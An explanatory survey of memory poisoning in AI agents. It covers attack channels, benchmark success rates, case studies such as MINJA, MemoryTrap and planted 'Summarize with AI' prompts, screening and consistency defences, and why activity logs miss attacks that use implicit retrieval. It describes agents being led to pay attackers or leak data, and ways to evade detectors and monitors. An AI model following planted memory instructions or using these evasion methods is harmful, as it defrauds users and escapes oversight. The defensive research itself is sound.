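# Tracking where an AI agent's memories come from, and detecting poisoned ones

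## What is agent memory, and how does it get poisoned?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out tasks by using tools, for example to read email, search files, run code or send payments. The model retains nothing between conversations, so the ordinary software around it, called the runtime, has to supply any earlier information the agent needs. The runtime gets this from agent memory, which is information the agent stores in one session and reads back in a later one. Each stored item is called an entry.

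Agents write many of these entries during ordinary work, so much of their memory comes from text that strangers wrote. Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content stored there so that it affects the agent's later behaviour. It is related to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. The threat analyst David Kasabji, interviewed in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says that an injected prompt usually stops working when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may come back weeks later, "in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with".

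One obvious defence is to record where each entry came from. Current systems have no robust way to do this, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

### What agents store

Dash and colleagues divide long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user and the world, such as preferences, policies or an address. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out. Procedural memory holds sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows whenever a task matches. A hostile entry does the most damage in procedural memory, because the agent carries out what it finds there instead of just considering it.

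Some systems store memories as short extracted facts, others keep linked notes or a graph of people and things, and some coding agents keep plain files of notes. Microsoft (2026) says its own and similar assistants remember preferred formats, details of past projects, key contacts and standing rules, such as a request to cite sources. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader definition of persistent state that includes permissions, credentials and lists of open commitments. It surveys 435 works and finds more research on accumulating and retrieving such state than on governing or undoing it. It also notes that a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a tool call, so an entry can affect what the agent does without persuading it of anything.

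### One entry, from email to payment

Suppose an agent handles a small company's correspondence and bills. An email arrives saying that a regular supplier has changed banks and that future invoices should be paid into a new account. The user asks for a summary of the day's mail, and while writing it, the agent also saves the new account number to memory.

Some days later, a consolidation step rewrites or merges entries into shorter ones, usually using a model. It combines the note with an older entry about payment terms into a single entry: the supplier's invoices are due in thirty days and are payable to the new account. The merged entry no longer mentions the email. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's latest invoice. The runtime searches the store for entries that resemble the request and adds the merged one to the model's context. The agent then calls the payment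 tool with the new account number.

The email may have come from the supplier, which really did change banks, or from somebody else who owns the account. The note, the merge, the search and the payment are the same either way.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack very close to the planted version. An attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent stores the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, the message goes to the attacker. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) sketches a variant in which a poisoned entry leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets the policy requirements, and a finance officer, relying on that report, approves the fraudulent payment.

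Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, reduce the whole cycle to two functions. Write M_t for the contents of memory after session t. Then

M_t = U(M_(t-1), τ_t)

Here τ_t, the trajectory, is everything that happened in the session, in order: the user's request, each action, each result that came back from a tool, the final answer. U stands for whatever the memory system does to turn the old store and the new trajectory into the new store, be it extracting facts, linking notes or merging entries. At the start of a session the runtime computes

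c_t = ρ(M_(t-1), x_t)

where x_t is the user's request and c_t is the text that the runtime places beside it in the model's context. The function ρ can be a plain similarity search or something far more elaborate. (Real agents also write to memory in the middle of a session, which this notation leaves out.)

In this set-up, the attacker attaches a piece of poisoned text to one tool result in one session and does nothing more. That tool result belongs to τ_t, so the text can influence a later session only by passing through U and then ρ, and it can be lost at either step. Mem0, a memory system in which a model extracts facts from each session, kept some form of an unoptimised planted text in about 61% of runs, compared with about 98% or more for the other four systems that Yang and colleagues tested. In one banking run with another system, Graphiti, the store held the planted text word for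 word, but retrieval returned only extracted relations between people and things, which did not include the planted part.

U also runs after every later session, and its input includes what the agent did under the poison's influence. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish persistence, where the runtime retrieves the original poisoned entry, from propagation, where later writes have carried the poison into new entries or previously clean ones. They observed both in all five systems, even though their benchmark excludes retrieved entries from the next write's input. In the supplier's case, the agent might note after the first payment that it paid the invoice to the new account without any problem. Two entries would then support the same account number, and the second would look like something the agent had learned from experience.

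In τ_t, the user's request and the tool results are still separate items, so when a memory is written, the runtime can distinguish words that came from the user from words that came from an outside email. But the definition of U doesn't require a memory system to keep that information.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

The usual threat model gives the attacker very little access. Dash and colleagues assume someone who can place content in web pages, documents, emails or tool outputs that the agent will read during normal work. This person cannot read or edit the memory store, change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), send messages as the user or watch the model reason. Torres and colleagues also distinguish attackers by what they know. Outsiders have only public information, whereas employees, contractors and vendors know colleagues' names and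 current projects and can write a more convincing email. The attacker has to cause a write to the store, get the desired content into it, and have the runtime retrieve the entry later. One successful write is enough, whereas prompt injection needs the hostile text in the model's context every time.

These limits on the attacker also matter for the defence, because someone who cannot access the memory store also cannot access a record of origin that the runtime keeps next to it.

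Earlier attacks assumed more access. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could insert entries directly into the agent's memory or knowledge base, and the attack worked only when the user's request contained a trigger phrase. Under those conditions, the agent retrieved the poisoned entries 82% of the time and the attack succeeded end to end 63% of the time, with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that doesn't need direct access. The attacker is an ordinary user who plants records by sending queries to an agent whose users all share one memory bank. In a medical setting, a question about one patient could then bring back another patient's data. MINJA's reported success rate was 98.2% for injecting a record and 76.8% for eliciting the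 harmful reasoning.

Torres and colleagues call both sets of assumptions impractical because the attacker needs access to either the store or the agent itself. This objection is fair for a personal assistant with private memory, but it is weaker against MINJA when all the staff of a hospital or company share one store, which Dong and colleagues argue is common.

### An instruction, a false fact, a document posing as policy

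Poisoned memories take different forms, and the form affects what a defender can notice. The simplest is an instruction. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory that falls for it leaks one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the false preference and leak every invoice from then on.

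Some poisoned memories, such as the colleague's new address and the supplier's new account, are false facts that contain no instructions. The agent uses them exactly as it should use true ones, and the harm comes entirely from the content being wrong.

A document posing as policy is worded as a description, but the agent follows it as a rule. Dash and colleagues use a network administration document that describes re-entering credentials at a certain site as standard procedure. The agent stores this as the organisation's network policy and applies it to every future case that seems to match. The boundaries between descriptions, rules and commands are not sharp, and storage blurs them further, because a memory system may well rewrite a command as a fact about what the user prefers.

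### How hostile content gets written

The same study by Dash and colleagues identifies four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. They differ in what sets off the write and in what decides the content:

- External content tells the agent to store something, and the agent stores it as given.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, for instance to save relevant information, and the model judges whether what it has just read qualifies.
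- The working context fills up or the session ends, and a model condenses the history into a summary that goes into memory. (Replacing a long working context by a summary in this way is compaction.)
- The agent finishes a task, judges that its way of working was reusable, and turns it into a stored procedure.

Nine weaknesses make these channels exploitable. Two are in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data or track which source a passage came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague criteria for saving and ask for summaries without mentioning sources. The other five are in the architecture. For example, the system stores whatever the model decides to save without checking it, and mixes user messages, tool results and old memories in one context. If an agent refines its own procedures, it can even come to trust a hostile step more with use, because it treats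 each run without an error as confirmation.

Dash and colleagues derived six classes of attack from this. They tested the attacks with their benchmark, MPBench, on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES. Both ran on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. In the table, "stored" is the share of attempts that put the attacker's content into memory, and "then used" is the share of those stored entries that influenced a later session.

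| Attack class | Channel | OpenClaw: stored / then used | HERMES: stored / then used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | External instruction | 18% / 44% | 43% / 86% |
| Command that takes effect after an ordinary "yes" from the user | External instruction | 68% / 14% | 76% / 93% |
| Repetition, so that a summary treats the content as important | Compaction | 45% / 11% | 85% / 70% |
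| False fact that fits the saving policy | Standing policy | 8% / 6% | 65% / 42% |
| Invented record of a past success | Standing policy | 32% / 12% | 73% / 35% |
| Hostile step inside a reusable procedure | Finished task | no such channel | 58% / 62% |

The paper calls the first figure in each pair the attack success rate. That name can mislead, because a stored entry does no harm unless it is retrieved. Multiplying the two figures gives the share of attempts that succeeded at both stages. For false facts, the class that includes the planted supplier email, that share is about 27% on HERMES and about 0.5% on OpenClaw.

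Both columns use the same model, so the gap must come from the design around it. HERMES saves more freely, and it places its memory in the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw saves more cautiously and retrieves an entry only when the agent calls a search tool. But saving and retrieving freely also makes an agent more useful on long tasks.

The absolute rates are less reliable than the comparison. They come from a single model, and for email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark put the hostile content in a block labelled as untrusted external data, which is not how an email reaches a real agent. Newer models are still vulnerable. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Yang and colleagues found that an unoptimised planted instruction took effect in a later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the memory system.

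### Outside the laboratory

The best evidence that people try to poison assistants' memories comes from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers looked at AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, written to plant promotional content in an assistant's memory. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button opened the reader's assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, in fields including health and finance. Ready-made tools for building such buttons were freely available.

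But Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they poisoned a memory. Their effectiveness varied by assistant and over time, and in several cases, behaviour reported earlier in Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, no longer occurred.

These links also fall outside the threat model above. The planted text arrives in the user's input box, as if the user had typed it, so a system that recorded only the channel would attribute the entry to the user.

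Researchers have shown more serious effects in products. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a vulnerability that Cisco researchers found in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A developer cloned a repository, let the agent help, and approved installing the packages it said were missing. Hostile content then reached the agent's memory, its global hooks (scripts that can run at every interaction) and the system prompt, and it remained active across projects and reboots. Anthropic closed this path in version 2.1.50 by removing user memories from the system prompt. The attack relied on installed software, so this attacker too had more power than in the usual threat model. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, is closer to that model. Its proof of concept uses indirect prompt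 injection to plant instructions in the long-term memory of an Amazon Bedrock agent.

The main public catalogues of security risks now include memory poisoning. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a list of techniques for attacking AI systems. The ATLAS entry *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers both stored memory and earlier messages in a conversation thread. A narrower entry, *Memory*, explains that the attack is possible because ordinary conversation controls what the assistant remembers, so anyone who can inject text into the conversation can inject memories.

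In December 2025, OWASP, a community project on software security, ranked "Memory & Context Poisoning" sixth on its list of risks for agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example. In that attack, according to Sotiropoulos, crafted text enters long-term memory and still produces wrong answers weeks later.

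### Provenance, lineage, integrity and truth

People who discuss these defences often use "trustworthy" loosely to cover at least four separate properties of a memory. The example of the supplier's bank account shows how a memory can have some of these properties and lack others.

Provenance is the record of where an entry came from, who wrote it, and through which channel it arrived. For the agent's first note, the record would list an email from outside the company as the source, along with the sender's address, the time, and the mail tool the agent used to read it.

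Lineage is the record of which earlier entries and sources an entry derives from. Ding and colleagues include it in provenance, which they say covers the "source, timestamp, and transformation" behind an item. Keeping the two separate is useful because one can be correct while the other is missing. After consolidation, the merged entry's provenance accurately shows that a model wrote it inside the agent's own system on a certain date. But this doesn't help anyone deciding on a payment unless a lineage record links the merged entry back to the email.

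Integrity means that nobody has altered the entry since the system wrote it, which software can check well. OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard*, a program that sits between an agent and its store, computes a cryptographic fingerprint of each protected entry and flags any whose fingerprint later changes. This catches an intruder who edits the store directly, but not the planted email, because the agent itself wrote the false account number and nobody has changed it since.

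Truth is whether the account belongs to the supplier, and none of the other three properties settles that. If the user dictated the number and got a digit wrong, the entry is false even though it came directly from the user. The genuine email comes from outside the company, just as the planted one does, and if the attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox, even the sender's address is the same. Provenance and lineage can show that a payment to this account rests on only one email. The runtime or the user then decides whether that is enough, and the user can still call the supplier on a number they had before the email came.

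## Can a poisoned memory be recognised by its text?

When a system has no record of where its entries came from, a defender can still inspect their text. In many proposed defences, the runtime does this at write time, checking each candidate entry before storing it and refusing those that look dangerous. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups write-time defences by method. Some scan the content, some admit only entries with verified provenance, and some score how unusual a candidate is, for example by comparing its meaning with that of other text. Scanning and scoring need only text, so a developer can add them to almost any agent.

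### How screening works, and what it catches

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, describes a four-stage screen. It is part of Aegis, an open-source memory layer from Karunanidhi's own company.

- Input checks reject text that is too long, too deeply nested or oddly encoded.
- A secrets detector finds passwords, keys and card numbers, mainly so that the agent doesn't store them.
- Fixed rules match the usual forms of an injected instruction, such as an attempt to override the developer's instructions.
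- A language model classifies the text. This stage is slower, so it runs only on some writes, including everything from an untrusted channel.

Karunanidhi tested this screen and several others on two sets of hostile instructions, direct ones addressed to the model and indirect ones hidden in content an agent reads. To measure false alarms, Karunanidhi also tested them on a set of harmless sentences full of words that detectors tend to react to.

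| Screen | Direct instructions caught | Indirect instructions caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% |
| ProtectAI's trained classifier | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% |
| Aegis without its language model | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| Aegis, all four stages | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the pipeline caught 83.2% of indirect instructions and flagged only 1.5% of the harmless sentences, but no single configuration achieved both figures. The full pipeline flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences. That is still good, and far better than ProtectAI's classifier, which would refuse about two in five harmless notes of this kind. The 62% in the fourth row is less impressive than it looks, because the injection rules caught none of the hostile samples. All of the detections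 came from the secrets detector, which flagged strings in those samples that resembled credentials.

So a good screen stops most overt instructions with few drawbacks, but it works less well when the text doesn't sound like an order. Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini to look for prompt injection in their attack emails. It flagged 85% of those containing orders but 6% of those containing false facts or polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained for this job, caught none of either.

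### Plain false statements

Karunanidhi then tested the Aegis screen on text with no instructions in it, using LongMemEval, a benchmark where the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 sessions of chat history. Aegis stored every exchange as a separate memory. For each question it retrieved the 15 closest matches, and a reader model answered from those alone.

For 120 of the questions, a language model wrote a plausible wrong answer and three short exchanges that stated it in ordinary conversation, reusing the question's key words. One question was how many playlists the user has; the correct answer was 20 and the planted answer was 15. The model wrote each set in a single pass, without testing it against the screen or the retrieval system.

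These 360 entries made up about 1.2% of the corpus, and they cut accuracy from 0.850 to 0.300. A poisoned entry ranked first for every question, and a fifth of the text that reached the reader model was poisoned. The screen refused none of the 360. When Karunanidhi loaded the full benchmark, the screen did refuse 109 of 124,462 genuine chat exchanges because they seemed to contain credentials.

The drop in accuracy includes questions the reader model declined to answer, so it is not an attack success rate. The test covers only one memory system. But the attacker made little effort, and a more determined one would presumably do at least as well.

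### Is falsity a property of text?

Karunanidhi argues that a better scanner would not have helped, because a scanner can't determine from the text whether a memory is false. A scanner that checks only the text must give identical text the same verdict. The sentence "the supplier has moved to a new account", followed by a number, may be true at one company and false at another, so the scanner will be wrong about one of them.

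This holds for private facts, which make up most of what a personal assistant stores, but less well for public ones. A language model can reject a false statement about the capital of France by using knowledge from outside the text. Some attackers also write carelessly, which can make a false memory recognisable from its text. Karunanidhi claims only that telling true from false "generally" requires something beyond the text.

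Karunanidhi adds that a screen able to spot the false entry would already have the right answer, so the agent would not need the memory. This is too strong, because another system may hold the answer but be too slow or expensive to consult on every request. The runtime could still check the entry against that system once, before storing it.

Storage can also remove the few hints that the original text contained. In a test from *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), someone mentioned in passing that a colleague had been promoted to administrator. In all ten attempts, the memory system stored this as a fact about her security clearance. The entry was a flat statement, with no sign that it began as a casual remark.

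Asking a model how far it trusts an entry has the same problem. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried this on a medical records agent. Their defence combined keyword rules, code checks and a model's judgement into a trust score between 0 and 1, and stored only entries with a high score. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with a score of 1.0, and 54 of them were poisoned. The weakness is not specific to these two models, which are now old. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also finds that an attacker can earn high trust just by sounding confident.

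### Documents that read like company policy

A document posing as policy is even harder to recognise by its text, because real policies also contain instructions for agents. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) placed 70 such documents, one at a time, in a memory store shared by three agents that write reports together. Sixty-five of the documents made the agents more likely to include an identifier, such as a customer or patient number, that data protection rules required them to leave out. The other five did not change how often the agents included it.

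Four safety classifiers checked the text when it entered the store, when an agent retrieved it and when the final report was ready. All four flagged all five entries modelled on AgentPoison and all five modelled on MINJA, the two earlier attacks. On the policy documents, IBM's Granite Guardian and ServiceNow's AprielGuard raised no alarm in 508 checks (the abstract gives 510, but the body and tables give 508), even though AprielGuard's training specifically covered memory poisoning. The more general classifiers, LlamaGuard 3 and WildGuard, flagged some of the documents or the resulting reports. Ahad and colleagues report that 54 of the 70 documents got past all four classifiers and still changed what the agents wrote.

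Ahad and colleagues designed the set to pass such filters, so the result shows that such documents exist, but not how often an attacker's first attempt would succeed. There were also only ten comparison entries. In a smaller test in the same paper, they replaced five of the documents with blunt commands to do the same thing. WildGuard flagged four of these, but AprielGuard and Granite Guardian flagged only one each.

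Better training might raise these figures, but it would not establish whether the company issued the document. A genuine policy can require customer numbers in a report, and its text may look just like that of the planted one.

### Forged records of the agent's own reasoning

The most encouraging result for recognising poisoned memories by their text comes from a narrower problem. Some agents store records of their own decisions, and an attacker can make an agent skip a safety check by forging a record that the check has already been done. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack and proposes a defence called SENTINEL. The attacker in this study has more access than the sender of an email. It can write to the memory store, for example through a compromised plugin, and mark its entries as the agent's own verified work.

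SENTINEL has five layers. Four are light filters for keywords, declared source, a numerical taint level based on that source, and suspicious patterns. The fifth, the Reasoning Guard, computes a forgery score

F = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

where each signal s lies between 0 and 1. The signals are:

- a text that reads like the agent's own reasoning but came from outside
- a claim about earlier runs that exceeds the number of matching entries in the store
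- a high density of stock phrases
- a claim of a perfect record over many runs
- an opening in a format typical of forgeries

The guard rejects an entry if F is above 0.5, so at least three signals have to fire.

On a medical records agent, the attack succeeded in all 50 trials on each of three models without a defence, and in none with SENTINEL. SENTINEL cut the success rate from 52% to 6% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 0% on a shopping agent. It rejected none of 326 harmless records. In the medical setting, removing SENTINEL's Reasoning Guard returned the attack's success rate to 100%, while removing any other layer made no difference.

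But Karamchandani and colleagues derived the list of stock phrases from their own attack's templates. In their tests, the guard gave no significant protection against forgeries reworded by someone who knew the patterns. Rahman and Kim (2026) also tested reworded forgeries, in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*. With GPT-4o, these worked in 295 of 300 trials without a defence and in all 300 with the paper's reproduction of SENTINEL. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, they worked only 44% of the time, apparently because the model often missed what the reworded text implied.

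Rahman and Kim also found that SENTINEL blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations, compared with the zero originally reported. The choice of harmless records probably explains much of the gap, since Rahman and Kim included genuine records worded like an audit log, which resemble the forgeries. They were promoting a rival defence, but their point is fair, because an agent that really has checked a source will write much the same sentence as an attacker falsely claiming that it has.

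### Comparing an entry with older ones

If the text of one entry isn't enough to identify it as poisoned, the runtime can compare the entry with the rest of the store. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a write-time consistency check of this kind, along with other defences, on 1,227 cases and ten models. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's later answer matched the attacker's target. "Split" means several plausible entries do harm only in combination, and "dormant" means an entry matters only in a particular later situation.

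| Defence | Single direct entry | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model as judge | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Combined defences | 4% | 12% | 14% |

The consistency check works very well against a single direct entry but much less well against split or dormant entries, which may not contradict anything when the runtime stores them.

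Checking for contradictions also requires an earlier, true entry. If the company's agent never stored the supplier's old account number, the planted one contradicts nothing. If it did, the two numbers conflict, but they would also conflict if the supplier had really changed banks. A rule that always prefers the older entry would leave the agent permanently out of date, and 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions test whether a system keeps up with changed facts. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the check barely lowered accuracy on clean tasks (from 94.4% to 93.7%), but those runs left out the hostile entry, so they don't show how many genuine changes the check would refuse. Since a contradiction doesn't show which entry is true, it is a good reason to ask the user.

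In the defence tested by Torres and colleagues, a language model fills in a seven-point checklist, which includes contradiction, before the agent saves anything. The strictest version let in about 15% of poisoned entries on three of four models, but 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. These results are much better than those from looking for injections, but they don't depend on the text alone, because the checklist also scores the source, from 1.0 for the user down to 0 for an untrusted outsider. The attackers in this test also didn't know about the defence.

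### Counting agreement

Another defence, A-MemGuard, relies on agreement among most memories. It compares the reasoning that different memories lead to and flags any memory whose reasoning differs from the rest. When Ahad and colleagues tested it on their policy documents, it caught 7 of 14 poisoned ones and blocked 8 of 10 legitimate compliance documents. Ten documents is a small sample, but a company could hardly use a filter that blocks anything like 80% of its real policies. Ahad and colleagues attribute the failure to checks that were designed for openly hostile text and handle formal institutional language badly.

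An attacker can also defeat this defence by repetition. Karamchandani and colleagues' attacker adds forged records that cite earlier forgeries, until the forgeries are the majority and the genuine records look odd. The attack on the medical agent succeeded every time against A-MemGuard, even when A-MemGuard used a language model as judge. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) uses the term "manufactured corroboration" for the general technique of planting several untrusted items to fake a consensus. Karunanidhi's three false exchanges per question also agree with one another.

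Corroboration is useful only if the sources are independent. Two emails from the same attacker should count as one source, even if they are worded differently, and the runtime can't detect their shared origin unless it has recorded where each entry came from.

### Checking against outside records

A system can check some claims against a record that the attacker doesn't control. Rahman and Kim's defence does this for forged safety checks. Trusted code in the runtime keeps a separate log of the safety steps that actually ran, and a secret key protects the log against tampering. When the agent proposes to skip a step because its memory records the step as done, the runtime looks in the log for that step and subject. If it finds no match, it runs the step.

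With this defence, the wording of the memory no longer matters. All 300 reworded attacks failed on each of three models, and the defence always let the agent skip a step that had really taken place. But it covers only the decisions that a developer has connected to it, and the log contains only what the agent did, so the defence does not help with facts such as a supplier's bank details.

The runtime needs a different reference for checking facts about the outside world. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that one patient's records have moved to another's against a database that the agent can't change, but they haven't built this. A company could similarly check bank details against its supplier register, as long as the agent can't update the register based on an email.

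## Why do activity logs not separate poisoned memories from legitimate ones?

If defenders can't tell from a memory's text that it is poisoned, they might be able to tell from the agent's activity. Security analysts often find intruders by examining records of what happened and in what order. A company that runs an AI agent can keep a tool-call log, which lists the tools the agent called, with times and sometimes arguments. It can also log each write to memory and record which accounts and programs opened which data.

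Many companies send activity logs to a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects events from many machines and checks them against rules. A rule might raise an alert when an account logs in from a new country and then downloads thousands of files. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) describes this as the standard fallback for companies that run agents, but objects that the attack has already succeeded by the time a query finds something. A bigger problem with planted memories is that the log may contain nothing a rule could use.

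### Two suppliers, one log

In the example of the supplier's bank account, either the supplier or an attacker wrote the email announcing the change. These are the events a company could log in each case:

| Day | The supplier wrote the email | An attacker wrote the email |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent calls the mail tool | Agent calls the mail tool |
| 1 | Agent writes an entry to memory | Agent writes an entry to memory |
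| 5 | Consolidation merges two entries | Consolidation merges two entries |
| 30 | Runtime adds the merged entry to the context (no tool call) | Runtime adds the merged entry to the context (no tool call) |
| 30 | Agent calls the payment tool | Agent calls the payment tool |

Any rule that matches one column also matches the other. The company could also log arguments, such as the account number and the sender's address, but the account number is new in both cases. The sender's address would expose a lookalike domain but not a hijacked mailbox. Storing that address with a memory is also already a simple form of provenance.

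Logs can settle whether the agent ran a safety check, as in Rahman and Kim's defence, but not who owns a bank account.

### Which retrievals leave a trace

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) examines what can be learned about a poisoned memory from a tool-call log. Leong represents each session as a graph. Each node is an operation (a write to memory, a retrieval, a processing step or an action), and an edge runs from one operation to another if the second uses the output of the first. Each node v has a type, a time and a value observable(v), which is 1 if the operation produces a logged tool call and 0 if it doesn't.

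Poisoned content gets from the store to a harmful action along some path in this graph. A tool-call log is certain to contain a retrieval from that path only if

for every path π from the stored content to the action, some retrieval r on π has observable(r) = 1.

Every path from the memory store to the agent's action has to pass through a logged retrieval. If even one path does not, an attack can use it without leaving a logged retrieval.

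Whether an activity log records a memory retrieval depends on how the developer built the agent. In some systems, the agent has to call a tool to search its memory. In others, the runtime adds entries to the model's context without a tool call, which is known as implicit retrieval. Of the two systems Dash and colleagues tested, a retrieval would appear in the log for OpenClaw but not for HERMES.

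In Leong's main experiments, a planted rule tells the agent to send messages to an outside address, and the attack succeeds if the agent does so in a later session. When the agent could get the address only through a logged retrieval tool, a retrieval came before the harmful action in all 289 eligible successes. These covered four models, two ways of searching memory, two ways of sending data out (email and document sharing) and 87 distinct scenarios.

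This is less impressive than it sounds, because an agent can hardly use an address before retrieving it. Leong concedes that this half of the claim is "close to analytic", meaning nearly true by definition. The total also overstates the statistical evidence, because many of the runs repeated the same scenario and so are not independent. Before collecting the data, Leong set a target of showing that the exception rate was at most 10%. Counted by scenario, none of the eight groups of runs met that target, and the upper bounds ranged from about 10% to 35%. The claim therefore depends more on the argument than on the count, and the argument holds only if there is no other way to get the address.

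The other half of the claim is that implicit retrieval removes the trace. Leong tested this on an independent attack by rebuilding a version of MINJA, in which the agent uses poisoned records of past tasks as examples. When a GPT-4.1 agent fetched the records with a tool, the log contained a call that returned the poisoned record before the harmful action in all 80 successful attacks. When the runtime supplied the record, the log contained no such call in any of the 141 successful attacks.

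Leong calls this result directional, meaning that it points the expected way but falls short of the standard set in advance, because the 141 successes came from nine distinct scenarios and the plan required ten. The agents had a memory search tool in both versions, but the prompt hinted at using it only when they had to fetch the records themselves. That hint makes the 80 of 80 less surprising, but it can't explain the zero in the other version. A similar contrast appeared on LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, again with GPT-4.1. Leong's detector, a classifier trained on sequences of tool calls, flagged 39 of 39 successful attacks when the agent retrieved the memory with a tool and 0 of 57 when the runtime retrieved it.

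In the MINJA test, the classifier still flagged sessions with implicit retrieval, which the log does not record, because other actions in those sessions looked suspicious. But its input contained no evidence that a memory was involved, so an analyst following up the alert would not know to check the agent's memory.

One might expect an agent to skip the logged lookup when the runtime has already put the entry in its context. Leong used to think so, and withdrew the idea after testing it. With the planted rule both in the context and in the store, Gemini 2.5 Pro retrieved it from the store in 108 of 108 runs, as did GPT-4.1. (The prompts told both models to check their memory, so they might behave differently without that instruction.)

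Writes can be visible or invisible in the same way, which gives four combinations. The figures in the table are for successful attacks:

| | Agent retrieves with a logged tool call | Runtime retrieves implicitly |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent writes with a logged tool call** | Log shows both the write and the retrieval | A rule looking for a write before a send flagged 24 of 28 |
| **Write leaves no tool call** | Leong gives no figure | Rules looking for a write or a retrieval before a send flagged 0 of 53 |

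The supplier example belongs in the top right cell, because the agent saved the first note itself and the runtime retrieved the merged entry. A log of writes may therefore help detect this kind of attack, but it does not reliably separate attacks from harmless activity. When Leong repeated the experiment and recorded what the agents had saved, the saved content was the attacker's in all 37 flagged successes, but the same rule also flagged 22 of 33 harmless sends.

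### Retrieving before acting is normal

An agent that looks up a colleague's address in memory and then emails the colleague performs the same operations as one that looks up an attacker's address and emails the attacker. When memory is the only source of the address, the attack requires the agent to retrieve it before sending, but agents are given memory so that they can retrieve information before they act.

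To measure how often this causes false alarms, Leong ran 13 models through 4,160 harmless sessions in which the agent had to email its team a status update. Some of the sessions had facts stored in memory for the agent to use. The classifier flagged 24.7% of sessions when looking up the memory was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. Although the classifier had 19 input features, it had in effect learned a single rule, flagging every harmless session in which a retrieval came before a send and none of the others.

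The false positive rate was between 76% and 100% for models that habitually consult their memory before acting, and zero for several that don't. So the detector flags a habit that developers generally want. The rate can also change for the same model. In these sessions, GPT-4.1 had to look facts up by their exact names, and it never retrieved any before sending an email. When it could search by meaning instead, it did so before sending 33 of 40 harmless emails.

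The same sequence appears when a model reads the planted rule and ignores it. In a small test of seven models, most of them run 20 times, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini retrieved memories before sending in every run but never sent anything to the attacker. An alert on these sessions would lead someone to a poisoned store, but it would give the wrong impression of what the agent had done.

A monitor could also check the recipient and raise an alert only if the message leaves the organisation. This check raised no false alarms in the first harmless sessions, because every email in them went to a colleague. Leong then ran 200 harmless sessions in which the task was to write to a client, a supplier or an auditor. The agents completed 129 external emails, and the check flagged all of them, as it would any email to an external recipient. A rule requiring both an external recipient and an earlier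 retrieval still flagged 58 of them, or 45%. A recipient check would be useless for supplier payments, because they all go to outside accounts.

### What the false alarms add up to

A false positive rate of 24.7% may sound tolerable for a detector that catches 98% of attacks. Whether it is depends on how common attacks are. The precision of a detector is the share of its alerts that are real:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

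Here r is the share of attacks that the detector catches, f is its false positive rate, and p is the share of sessions that contain an attack.

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions and 1% of them contain an attack, which is probably a far higher rate than most companies face. The detector catches 98 of the 100 attacks, but it also flags about 2,445 (24.7%) of the 9,900 harmless sessions. So 98 of its 2,543 alerts are real, a precision of 3.85%.

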